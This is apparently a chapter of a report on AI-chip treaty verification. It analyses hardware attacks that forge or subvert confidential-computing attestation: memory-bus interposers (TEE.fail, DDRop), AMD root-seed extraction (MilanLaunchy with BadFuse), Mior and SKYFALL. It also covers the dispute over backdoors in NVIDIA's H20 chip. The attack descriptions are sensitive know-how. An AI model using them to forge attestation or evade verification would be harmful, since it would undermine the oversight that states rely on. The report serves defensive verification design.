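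In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from an enclave running Secret Network, a blockchain service. Replacing the stolen attestation key would not have prevented this. All of the service's machines share one master key, so breaching one machine gave them the secrets of the whole network. A verifier that encrypted its test questions under one key for every data centre would run the same risk.

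Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest server chips, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It doesn't stop someone from recording the memory bus, and with the feature switched on, the researchers extracted a customer program's signing keys from a standard cryptographic program. AMD's own attestation keys derive from a root seed, which researchers extracted by a different method.

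The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. But careful use by a state would probably go undetected, since an attestation report signed with a stolen key looks genuine.

### DDRop

The second attack, by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, exploits the lack of freshness protection. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an active interposer that drops chosen writes to memory without the processor detecting it. The old contents stay in place, and the processor later decrypts them as if they were current.

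The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The board is small and takes minutes to install. It runs at DDR5's full speed, so it doesn't cause the slowdown that could have revealed TEE.fail. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

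On Intel TDX, the researchers attacked the page tables, which translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into locations in physical memory. Intel's trusted firmware controls these tables so that the hypervisor cannot give one virtual machine access to another's memory. The researchers suppressed the writes that should have blanked a new table, leaving it with contents they had chosen. Their virtual machine could then reach any location in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

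The researchers demonstrated two uses for this access. In the first, an attacker starts its own virtual machine with any software and replaces the launch measurement with that of an approved program. When the attacker requests an attestation report, Intel's firmware signs the false measurement with the server's genuine key.

The second use is against someone else's virtual machine. TDX has a debug setting that allows the hypervisor to read a machine's memory, and it must be off in normal operation. The attacker can overwrite the stored setting but doesn't have the victim's encryption key, so whatever it writes decrypts to random bits. Each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of switching debugging on. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five will succeed. The attacker can then copy the victim's memory and restore the original ciphertext.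 The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.

#### Intel's stronger mode

TDX normally runs in what Intel calls logical integrity mode. Some processors also offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which stores a short check code with each line of memory. The code takes up space otherwise used for error correction, so the server becomes somewhat worse at repairing memory faults.

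The code depends on the ciphertext, its address and the encryption key, so it detects data that has been altered, moved or written under another virtual machine's key. This stops the debug attack, because the attacker has to write into the victim's memory with the wrong key. But the code doesn't include a count of writes, so if a write is dropped, the old data still matches its old code. An attacker can therefore still forge the measurement of its own virtual machine.

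In treaty verification, this mode would help protect the verifier's test questions from DDRop, but not from a dictionary attack like TEE.fail. It would not prevent the false measurement, which is the greater danger to the verifier because the prover normally starts the virtual machines that the verifier wants to check.

A failed attack in this mode also leaves ambiguous evidence. The processor marks the affected data as corrupt, and if Intel's trusted firmware then tries to use it, TDX shuts down. The verifier would see the server stop responding. An uncorrectable fault in an ordinary memory module can have the same effect, so the prover could blame the shutdown on faulty memory.

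#### The results on AMD

DDRop can also interfere with virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks freshness too, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forging a measurement only on Intel TDX. Battering RAM had already falsified AMD's attestation on older memory by exploiting the same lack of freshness, so a verifier should not treat the narrower DDRop result as evidence that AMD's attestation is safe.

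### The vendors' responses

Intel and AMD ruled TEE.fail out of scope in advisories published on 28 October 2025. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations". AMD had given much the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin on a report by researchers, some of whom later worked on DDRop.

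AMD does sometimes issue fixes for attacks it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and lies outside the company's threat model, yet AMD released firmware updates in December 2025 as an extra precaution. AMD probably acted in that case because firmware could fix the problem. Memory encryption, by contrast, is built into the processor's circuits, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change it on existing chips. Software makers can add their own countermeasures, but the researchers expect these to be expensive.

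A table in Intel's technical paper on memory protection, as revised in April 2026, lists what each mode protects against. For physical attacks, it lists partial confidentiality and no replay protection in both modes. It lists partial integrity protection in the stronger mode and none in the normal mode. DDRop, disclosed five months later, falls under the exclusion for replay.

NVIDIA does not seem to have published an advisory on TEE.fail. Its GPUs' confidential mode is meant to withstand tampering with the link between processor and GPU, but it relies on the processor to protect main memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that the mode on Hopper and Blackwell works only with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, so a data centre using it cannot avoid the weakness by switching between Intel and AMD processors.

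Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. This appears to concern its Versal line of programmable chips, not its server processors. Shielding the silicon also would not stop an interposer, because an interposer sits outside the processor.

### What a prover could do with these attacks

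De Meulemeester and colleagues write that rogue technicians, people who intercept deliveries, and governments that compel the operator to cooperate might get brief access to a cloud server. A prover doesn't need these routes because it owns the building. It also controls the operating system and hypervisor, as the attacks require, and it can practice with the board designs that the DDRop team has published. But it must still avoid being caught, and the four attacks differ in how much evidence they leave for an inspector.

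| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Effect on attestation | Must the device stay in the server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | about $1,000 | Forged Intel SGX reports | No, only until the key is out |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under $50 | Falsified AMD SEV-SNP attestation | Yes, while the attack runs |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Forged Intel SGX and TDX reports | No, only until the key is out |
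| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | False measurement in a genuine Intel TDX report | Yes, while the attack runs |

#### A key stolen in advance

A prover could use TEE.fail on a server in its own laboratory, where the bulky equipment and slowed memory would not matter. It could then remove the interposer and install the server normally in the declared data centre. An inspector who later opened the server would find ordinary hardware, while another computer signed reports that appeared to come from it.

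Forged processor reports defeat the random demands for attestation. In the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the prover could keep 100 of them on a hidden training run and answer every demand on time with a forged report. If the demand also covered the GPU, the prover could probably send a genuine GPU report, since that report does not identify the model the GPU is running.

If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the prover could cover the whole site with one stolen key. The verifier should therefore keep a list of the processors installed there and reject reports from all others. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such lists, together with checks that a machine is in a secure location. With a list, hiding work on 100 GPUs would require the keys of the 13 servers that contain them, which is harder for the prover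 but not prohibitively so.

The list is useful only if the keys were still secret when the verifier drew it up. Intel's design for multiprocessor servers may offer a remedy. According to Johnson and colleagues, such a server generates random platform keys on site and derives its attestation identity from them. The owner can delete these keys and create new ones, which Intel's registration service must then certify. If inspectors examined a server, watched it create new keys and listed only the new identity, a key stolen earlier should no longer help the prover. The verifier would still rely on Intel's service and would need guards, cameras or seals from then on, because the prover could extract the new key in the same way as the old one.

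#### An interposer that stays in place

DDRop doesn't give the prover a key that it can use elsewhere, so the interposer has to be present in each server that gives a false report. Inspectors might find the interposer by opening the server, but they won't detect it by measuring the speed of the memory.

Suppose the data centre has 1,250 servers and 13 of them contain an interposer. Inspectors who arrive without warning and open 11 servers at random have about an 11 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they open 50, the chance is about 41 per cent, and with 250 it is about 95 per cent. Even an 11 per cent chance would deter a state that expected to lose nine times as much from exposure as it gained from cheating. The inspections could not detect a key that had already been stolen with TEE.fail.

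The calculation assumes that inspectors would recognise an interposer on sight. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an attacker could also swap in modified memory modules before delivery. A module with the extra circuit built in might look normal from the outside. Inspectors could compare modules with trusted samples under X-ray, or the two sides could choose modules at random from a common stock. Either method costs much more per server than a visual inspection.

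Inspection also comes too late to protect the verifier's own secrets, such as its test questions. Once the prover has read the questions, it can train a model to answer them, even if inspectors later remove the interposer. The verifier would do better to send only a few questions to each server and replace them often.

### Memory inside the GPU package

Main memory is easy to attack because it sits on removable modules whose connectors accept an interposer. A data-centre GPU keeps most of its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the manufacturer seals into the same package as the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the GPU holds model weights and data there unencrypted while it computes. To read them, an attacker would have to open the package and probe very dense wiring, with a high chance of destroying the GPU.

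Unencrypted memory inside the package is therefore safer against interposers than encrypted memory outside it. In-package memory also helps verifiers, because a failed attack leaves a dead or damaged chip that inspectors can examine. A state could destroy any number of GPUs while practising in its laboratory, but it would have to explain each one lost in the declared data centre.

HBM does not protect attestation, however, because the virtual machine that sends the GPU its work runs on the processor and uses ordinary memory modules. According to the same paper, anyone who compromises that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check this way without touching GPU memory.

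The Vera Rubin NVL72 may change part of this, because it uses NVIDIA's own Vera processors instead of Intel's or AMD's. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its protected domain includes 36 of them alongside the GPUs. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors do not automatically apply to Vera. But a verifier would still need to know whether Vera's memory protection ensures freshness and varies its ciphertexts, and a general promise to protect memory doesn't establish that. Using NVIDIA's processors as well as its GPUs would also make the verifier more dependent on NVIDIA.

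A future chip could keep counts of memory writes inside the sealed package, where they would need no tree because an attacker could not restore old ones. It could also bring back the tree for a small part of main memory. TEE.fail took the attestation key from one small enclave, and DDRop attacked page tables and control data. With the usual 4 KB pages and 8-byte entries, the page tables for 1 TB of memory take up about 2 GB. That is four times what Intel's PC enclaves could protect, and one more level of the tree would cover it.

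This would block the known routes to a forged report at a fraction of the cost of protecting the whole server. The rest of memory would still lack freshness, so an attacker might be able to alter an approved program after launch by restoring old data. The verifier's test questions would also remain open to a dictionary attack unless the program handling them kept them inside the protected part.

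## AMD's attestation keys and the extraction of a root seed

Better memory encryption would not prevent every forged report, because an attacker may also reach the signing keys through the chip's firmware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) describe doing this to an AMD server processor with software alone. They extracted the secret number from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With it they could sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

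### From the fuses to AMD's root key

Each AMD server processor contains a small separate computer called the AMD Secure Processor. It runs its own firmware, manages the encryption keys of confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. The secret number, called the root seed, is 256 bits long and unique to the chip. It is stored in fuses, tiny links in the silicon that a pulse of high voltage permanently changes from 0 to 1. Five steps lead from the seed to a report that a distant party can check:

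1. When the server starts, the boot ROM, a program built permanently into the chip, reads the seed. It then locks the fuses so that no other software can read them until the next power cycle.
2. The boot ROM hashes the seed a number of times that depends on the firmware version, and passes only the result to the firmware.
3. The firmware derives a private signing key from this result, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK).
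4. When a virtual machine requests a report, the secure processor fills in the measurement, the settings and the firmware versions, and signs the report with the VCEK.
5. The verifier asks AMD's key distribution service for the certificate that matches this chip and these versions. An intermediate AMD key has signed the certificate, and AMD's root key has signed the intermediate key.

A cloud company can also load its own signing key into the chip, through a channel that the VCEK protects. A treaty verifier should refuse reports signed with such a key, since accepting them would require also trusting a company under the prover's jurisdiction.

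Intel's chain has an extra link, because a key tied to the processor and its firmware version certifies a second key, which signs the reports. Both keys belong to Intel-signed enclaves that run on the main processor and use ordinary memory, so TEE.fail could take the certifying key from the memory bus. AMD's secure processor has its own internal memory. NVIDIA burns a key into each GPU at the factory and certifies it there. Each of the three chains ends at a root key that a single company controls.

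### One key for each firmware version

AMD's original encrypted virtual machines, sold as SEV, relied on one permanent signing key per chip. Each attestation report included the firmware version, but a compromised chip could give a false one. An attacker could install old firmware with a known vulnerability, extract the key, and sign reports listing the newest version. Updating the firmware afterwards didn't help, because the key stayed the same.

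With SEV-SNP, which first appeared on the EPYC 7003 series, code-named Milan, AMD made the key depend on the version. Suppose there can only ever be three versions and the root seed is 9D3A. The boot ROM applies a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It applies it once for version 3, twice for version 2 and three times for version 1:

| Firmware installed | Hashes applied to the seed | Value the firmware receives | Other values it can compute |
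|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 1 | 41F0 | C7B2 and 085E |
| Version 2 | 2 | C7B2 | 085E |
| Version 1 | 3 | 085E | None |

If version 1 has a vulnerability, an attacker can learn 085E and sign reports as version 1. Signing as version 2 requires C7B2, which the attacker cannot compute from 085E. A customer who rejects all reports below version 2 is therefore safe again, even though the attacker still has the old key.

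A chip running version 3 can, however, hash 41F0 to get the older values, and AMD uses this to let an updated server issue reports under an earlier version number. On real chips, the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode each have a version number from 0 to 255. The hashing continues from one layer to the next, so the final key depends on all three numbers.

AMD's security bulletins specify which numbers customers should require in attestation reports. For a flaw fixed in late 2025, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives a minimum SEV firmware number of 5 on the EPYC 9005 series and 28 on the 9004 series. A verifier could automatically check every report it receives against these minimums.

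This only works while the seed stays secret. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) presents the first comprehensive formal model of that interface, including attestation and key derivation. But a model of the software interface cannot show that the circuits around the fuses protect the seed. AMD does not publish how those circuits work, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer them.

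### The extraction on EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used AMD EPYC 7413 processors on a Tyan S8036GM2NE motherboard running Ubuntu 22.04. They installed their altered firmware through the board's management controller, a small computer that lets administrators run a server remotely. An attacker with the same access would not have to open the server's case.

The first of the attack's two parts, MilanLaunchy, exploits a mistake in how Milan's boot ROM checks encrypted firmware, and lets attackers run their own code on the secure processor. AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021 without technical details. Nobody can change a boot ROM after manufacture, and Milan lets the server's owner reinstall an old bootloader, so the flaw remains exploitable for the life of the chip.

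To fix the problem, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware in 2021 and raised the bootloader's version number. An attacker who went back to the old bootloader would then get only the keys for the lowest version, like 085E in the example. Shen and Qin agree that this worked against MilanLaunchy alone.

BadFuse, the other part, gets around this remedy. AMD had stopped firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but firmware could still write to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this write access to recover the seed. An attacker with the seed can use any computer to compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin have published the code for the whole attack.

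#### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first set publication for 24 February, then asked to delay it until 12 May because the problem also affected its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary". It reasoned that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

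AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) describes a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. It does not mention BadFuse.

AMD is right about a server that stays on modern firmware, but in confidential computing the attacker is the server's operator, who chooses what firmware to install. The 2021 remedy let customers recognise old firmware by its version number, but someone with the root seed can sign a report with any version number. New firmware cannot fix this either, because the attacker runs the old firmware during the attack.

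#### How far the result reaches

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one processor model from one generation. AMD's next two generations, built on its Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs, also compare the decrypted firmware with a stored hash, which blocks MilanLaunchy. An attacker would need another way to run code on the secure processor before trying BadFuse on these chips. Researchers had already recovered seeds from AMD chips up to Milan by disturbing their supply voltage, but this method usually requires opening the server.

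Each seed also works for only one chip, so an attacker must repeat the work on every server it wants to impersonate. Both ways of recovering the seed permanently change some of the chip's fuses. Inspectors might notice the change if they started the server with official firmware and compared its signature with AMD's certificate, although Shen and Qin did not test this check.

A treaty could ban Milan processors from declared data centres. AMD has a separate root certificate for each processor family, so a verifier's software could reject every Milan report. Newer chips are a harder problem, because the verifier cannot tell which of them have an undiscovered flaw of the same kind. Milan went on sale in 2021, and outside researchers did not publish a way to get the seed with software until 2026. A state with the same chips could have found it earlier and kept it secret.

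### Mior and SKYFALL

Two further attacks on AMD servers became public in November 2026, and both stay within the threat model that AMD accepts. AMD expects that a hostile cloud provider may run a malicious hypervisor, install malicious devices, misconfigure the platform and start a virtual machine incorrectly, according to its slides *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022). It trusts the provider only to keep the service available.

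XCA's *Mior* (2026), a summary by the ETH Zurich team that found the attack, describes how a server's operator can interfere with start-up, when the secure processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers diverted the processor's writes to a device they controlled. The secure processor's checks succeeded, but part of the real table remained empty, including the entry that should protect the table itself.

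The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the secure processor signed reports that described the harmless software. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding did not prevent either result.

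Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the main processor), as well as a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The team tested it on a single EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but could not test them because it had no such machine whose BIOS it could change.

Like DDRop on Intel, Mior puts a false measurement in a report with a genuine signature. But it works without an interposer, so inspectors who opened the server would find nothing unusual on the memory bus. The extra device might not look suspicious either, because an AI server normally contains eight GPUs.

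Earlier in 2026, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) had also forged AMD reports from software, by misdirecting traffic inside the processor during start-up. AMD's fix for that attack did not remove the separate flaw that Mior uses. Researchers keep finding ways to disrupt the same stage of start-up, so a verifier should expect them to find more.

SKYFALL leaks data rather than forging reports. The attacking hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has copied part of the machine's saved state into its cache, a small store of recently used data, and it skips the usual clean-up. The hypervisor can then recover the data by measuring how long certain instructions take.

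Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used this to recover a disk encryption key. They had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, but they believe a real attacker could reach the same moment by running the machine one step at a time. *SKYFALL*, their summary, reports that they also recovered decrypted microcode and memory reserved for low-level system management. Under a treaty, an attack like this would threaten the verifier's test questions.

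| Attack | Demonstrated on | What the attacker gains | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | EPYC 7003 (Milan) | The root seed, and so valid reports for any version | For MilanLaunchy, higher version numbers since 2021; for BadFuse, none |
| Mior | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Access to a protected machine's memory; false measurements | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
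| SKYFALL | EPYC server processors | Data from a protected machine, including keys | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD sends the platform firmware to server makers, who pass it on to the owners. In a declared data centre, the prover would install it and the verifier would see the new version number in later reports. This check is adequate for Mior and SKYFALL if the chip's seed is secret, but if a Milan chip's seed has leaked, the prover can sign the new version number without installing the firmware.

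Switching to Intel would not avoid the need for constant updates. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities that same week. They included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable.

### Reports from a machine that is not there

A dishonest cloud company with an extracted seed would still have to lure a customer into a fake enclave. A prover needs only the signed report, and can use the seed to forge one on a laptop for a server that is switched off, in another building, or being used for a forbidden training run.

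Preparing many servers also takes less labour with a software attack. A prover using TEE.fail would need technicians to attach equipment to each machine. An attack through the management controller needs only a network connection and some restarts, so preparing all 1,250 servers in the earlier example would take little more labour than preparing 13.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to be tamper-evident, like nuclear inspectors' equipment, because no hardware can be tamper-proof against a state. A seal on the case can reveal tampering, but it would stay intact during an attack through the management controller. The verifier would also have to control the connection to that controller and regularly check the firmware stored on the motherboard.

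Even these measures would not help if the prover had extracted the seed before inspectors arrived. On Intel's multiprocessor servers, inspectors may be able to watch the machine create new platform keys, but an AMD chip keeps the same seed in its fuses for life. The verifier would therefore need AMD chips that had been under joint guard since they left the factory, before the prover could run any firmware on them.

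Attestation can fail even when every key is safe. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections that include an attestation report. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and all seven let an attacker make a client check a legitimate server and then send its data to a compromised one. A prover could use this attack to collect the verifier's test questions on a machine whose keys it had already extracted.

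### Stolen chip keys and misused root keys

A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen chip key only if it learns of the theft. If the thief has only the key for one firmware version, the verifier can require a newer version. If the thief has the root seed, the verifier can remove that chip from its list of accepted chips and still accept reports from the rest.

Anyone who holds AMD's root key can generate a signing key on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to an AMD processor, and sign reports for a chip that was never made, all without attacking any hardware. A verifier that follows the standard procedure will trace the signature to AMD's root key and accept the report, because every certificate in the chain is valid. Rejecting one chip would not solve the problem, and replacing the root key would affect every processor in that family.

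A verifier could make false certificates harder to use by recording each registered chip's public key during an inspection, then rejecting any certificate for that chip that contains a different key. But every firmware update changes this key, called the VCEK, so the verifier would soon need another certificate from AMD. Inspectors could attend each update and record the new key at the machine, or AMD could issue certificates for the next several version numbers in advance.

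The companies that certify websites face a similar problem. Browsers now expect them to enter certificates in public logs, so that a website's owner can spot one it never requested. A treaty could require chip makers to log their certificates too. Both states could then check that the log contained only one key for each chip and firmware version, and a verifier would reject any certificate missing from the log.

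A log or a recorded key would not help if someone copied the seeds from AMD. When a verifier requests a certificate, it sends only the chip's identity and version numbers. AMD can evidently work out the matching public key without contacting the chip, which suggests that it keeps each chip's seed or something equivalent. Anyone with access to those records could sign reports with the same keys the inspectors had recorded.

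| What the attacker has | Reports it can forge | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| One versioned key | One chip, at that firmware version or older | Demand newer firmware |
| One chip's root seed | One chip, at any version | Remove the chip from its list |
| The maker's copies of the seeds | Every chip in the records, at any version | Stop accepting those chips |
| The maker's root key | Any number of real or invented chips | Accept only keys that inspectors have recorded or that appear in a shared log |

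A future chip could remove the risk from stored seeds by generating its own secret and giving the maker only the public key. AMD could then no longer certify new versions without contacting the chip. The verifier would still have to trust the maker to have built the chip honestly, and the United States, which has the most influence over AMD because the company is American, might well be a party to the treaty.

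### Replacing the signature algorithm

A forger who could break AMD's signature algorithms would not need to steal a key. AMD signs attestation reports with ECDSA, and its firmware and certificates with RSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity offices warned of a nearer threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread danger, but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption,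 but they also recommended moving quickly.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA wants operators to be able to swap one algorithm for another, and that a deadline under CNSA 2.0, its rules for national security systems, falls on 1 January. DiMolfetta (2026) also reports a warning, in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

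AMD could probably switch its reports to a quantum-resistant signature. Firmware derives the signing key and signs the report, and the root seed is a random number that could also produce a quantum-resistant key. The repeated hashing could stay, because quantum computers are much less effective against hash functions. But AMD would have to change the report's format, which reserves 512 bytes for the signature. Signatures under ML-DSA, the main new US standard, take up between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes.

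Milan's boot ROM contains the hash of an AMD public key and uses that key to check the firmware's RSA signature before running it. Shen and Qin found RSA signatures on Zen 4 and Zen 5 firmware as well. Someone who could forge these signatures could give malicious firmware the highest version number, and the boot ROM would supply it with the corresponding secret. Signing attestation reports with a new algorithm would not help, because the malicious firmware could derive the new keys too. Nobody can rewrite the boot ROM, so the only complete remedy would be new chips.

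Replacing the processors would be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that new on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If replacement processors took as long, a treaty could rely on chips with a broken firmware check for up to eight years. A prover that discovered the break would also have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

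Some proposals for purpose-built treaty hardware have the same weakness. Ansari describes one in which thousands of tiny blocks on an AI chip each check a licence before allowing the chip to work. The blocks would use ECDSA circuits and public keys in read-only memory, so no update could change either. A safer design would have the boot ROM check two signatures on all firmware, made with unrelated algorithms, one of them based only on hash functions. A forger would then have to break both algorithms to get their own code onto the chip. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules already recommend hash-based signatures for firmware.

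## The dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip and trust in a foreign vendor

Certificate logs and second signatures don't help if the chip maker builds a hidden function into the chip. China and the United States have already had a public dispute over this possibility. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 GPU, meaning hidden ways to enter or control the chip without its owner's consent. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips. The company denied that the chip had a backdoor.

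### The summons and the denial

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC gave three reasons for summoning NVIDIA. It said that NVIDIA's chips had recently turned out to have serious security problems, that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The CAC did not name a faulty component or describe a test. It asked NVIDIA for an explanation and "relevant proof materials", according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

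The CAC was right about the lawmakers. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks to catch smuggled chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsored the House version, told Reuters that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. That would be a form of remote control, but it was separate from the bill. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could weaken a chip's security.

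NVIDIA responded on the day of the summons, denying that anyone could use a backdoor to access or control its chips remotely, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. In a later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against adding such features in future. It compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to optional monitoring software that the owner controls.

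Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

### Location checks since the summons

TechSpot reports that timing a chip's replies to a remote server could identify the country the chip is in. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so whatever replied is within 1,000 km and cannot be in mainland China. But this method only locates a machine that holds the chip's key. A smuggler who had extracted the key could set up an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shanghai.

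The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether such checks are feasible. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on the H100. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account, if accurate, shows that NVIDIA could build such a feature but is not evidence that it had hidden one in the H20.

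The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act as drafted allows for facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence to connect. A Chinese data centre using such chips would depend on American permission to operate, and the control would be public instead of hidden.

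Some treaty proposals include similar controls. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that limit their own performance unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation of compliance. In one version, a few of the prover's own chips issue these confirmations while the verifier monitors every request. The verifier can then see which chips are working but cannot switch them off.

China has begun to allow imports of the H200, a more powerful chip from the same generation as the H20. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). This suggests that China accepts some risk from NVIDIA chips in commercial use, but it doesn't show that the H20 was safe or that the CAC's concern was insincere.

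### What evidence could have settled the dispute

| Claim | Made by | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The H20 has backdoors | CAC | No known test or technical finding |
| NVIDIA's tracking technology is mature | CAC, citing US experts | Prototypes on the H100 and Foster's account |
| NVIDIA's remote-shutdown technology is mature | CAC, citing US experts | A proposal to require it, but no known demonstration |
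| NVIDIA's GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches | NVIDIA | The company's word |

The CAC could have proved its case with one demonstration, in which a laboratory that both sides accepted sent a secret command to several unmodified H20s and they all shut down. NVIDIA had the harder task of proving that no such command exists.

A denial proves little because an honest company and a dishonest one would issue the same statement. It does give NVIDIA something to lose if someone later finds a backdoor. But management might not know about a backdoor that a supplier or a single engineer added, and a government might forbid the company to disclose one.

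Testing can't rule out a backdoor either. Suppose a chip shuts down only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities would take about 10^18 years, even with 10,000 chips each testing a billion numbers a second.

Reading the source code would reveal more, provided reviewers could confirm that the chip runs that code. Baker and colleagues point out that secure boot has firmware attest to itself, so malicious firmware might conceal its own changes. The hidden function could also be in the circuits. Reviewers would then need to check the design files for backdoors and confirm that the manufactured chip matches them, for instance by dismantling sample chips layer by layer.

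A designer can also disguise a backdoor as a mistake. There is no sign that AMD deliberately introduced the flaw in Milan's boot ROM, but a deliberate one could look the same. For a treaty, intent matters less than effect, because a prover can exploit an accidental flaw as well as a deliberate one.

A clean attestation report does not rule out a hardware backdoor, because the chip does not hash its own circuits. Two chips with the same firmware could therefore produce equally valid reports even if one had an extra circuit that responds to a secret command. The report's signature also depends on a key certified by the vendor whose honesty is in dispute.

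China could have reduced the risk by running its H20s on a network with no outside connection, though this would not have settled the question. Remote commands could not then have reached the chips directly, but a hidden function might still have responded to a date or to a pattern in a model file. Baker and colleagues warn that such isolation may prevent a treaty verifier from making randomly timed attestation requests, which need a connection to the chips.

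### Replacing the vendor's keys

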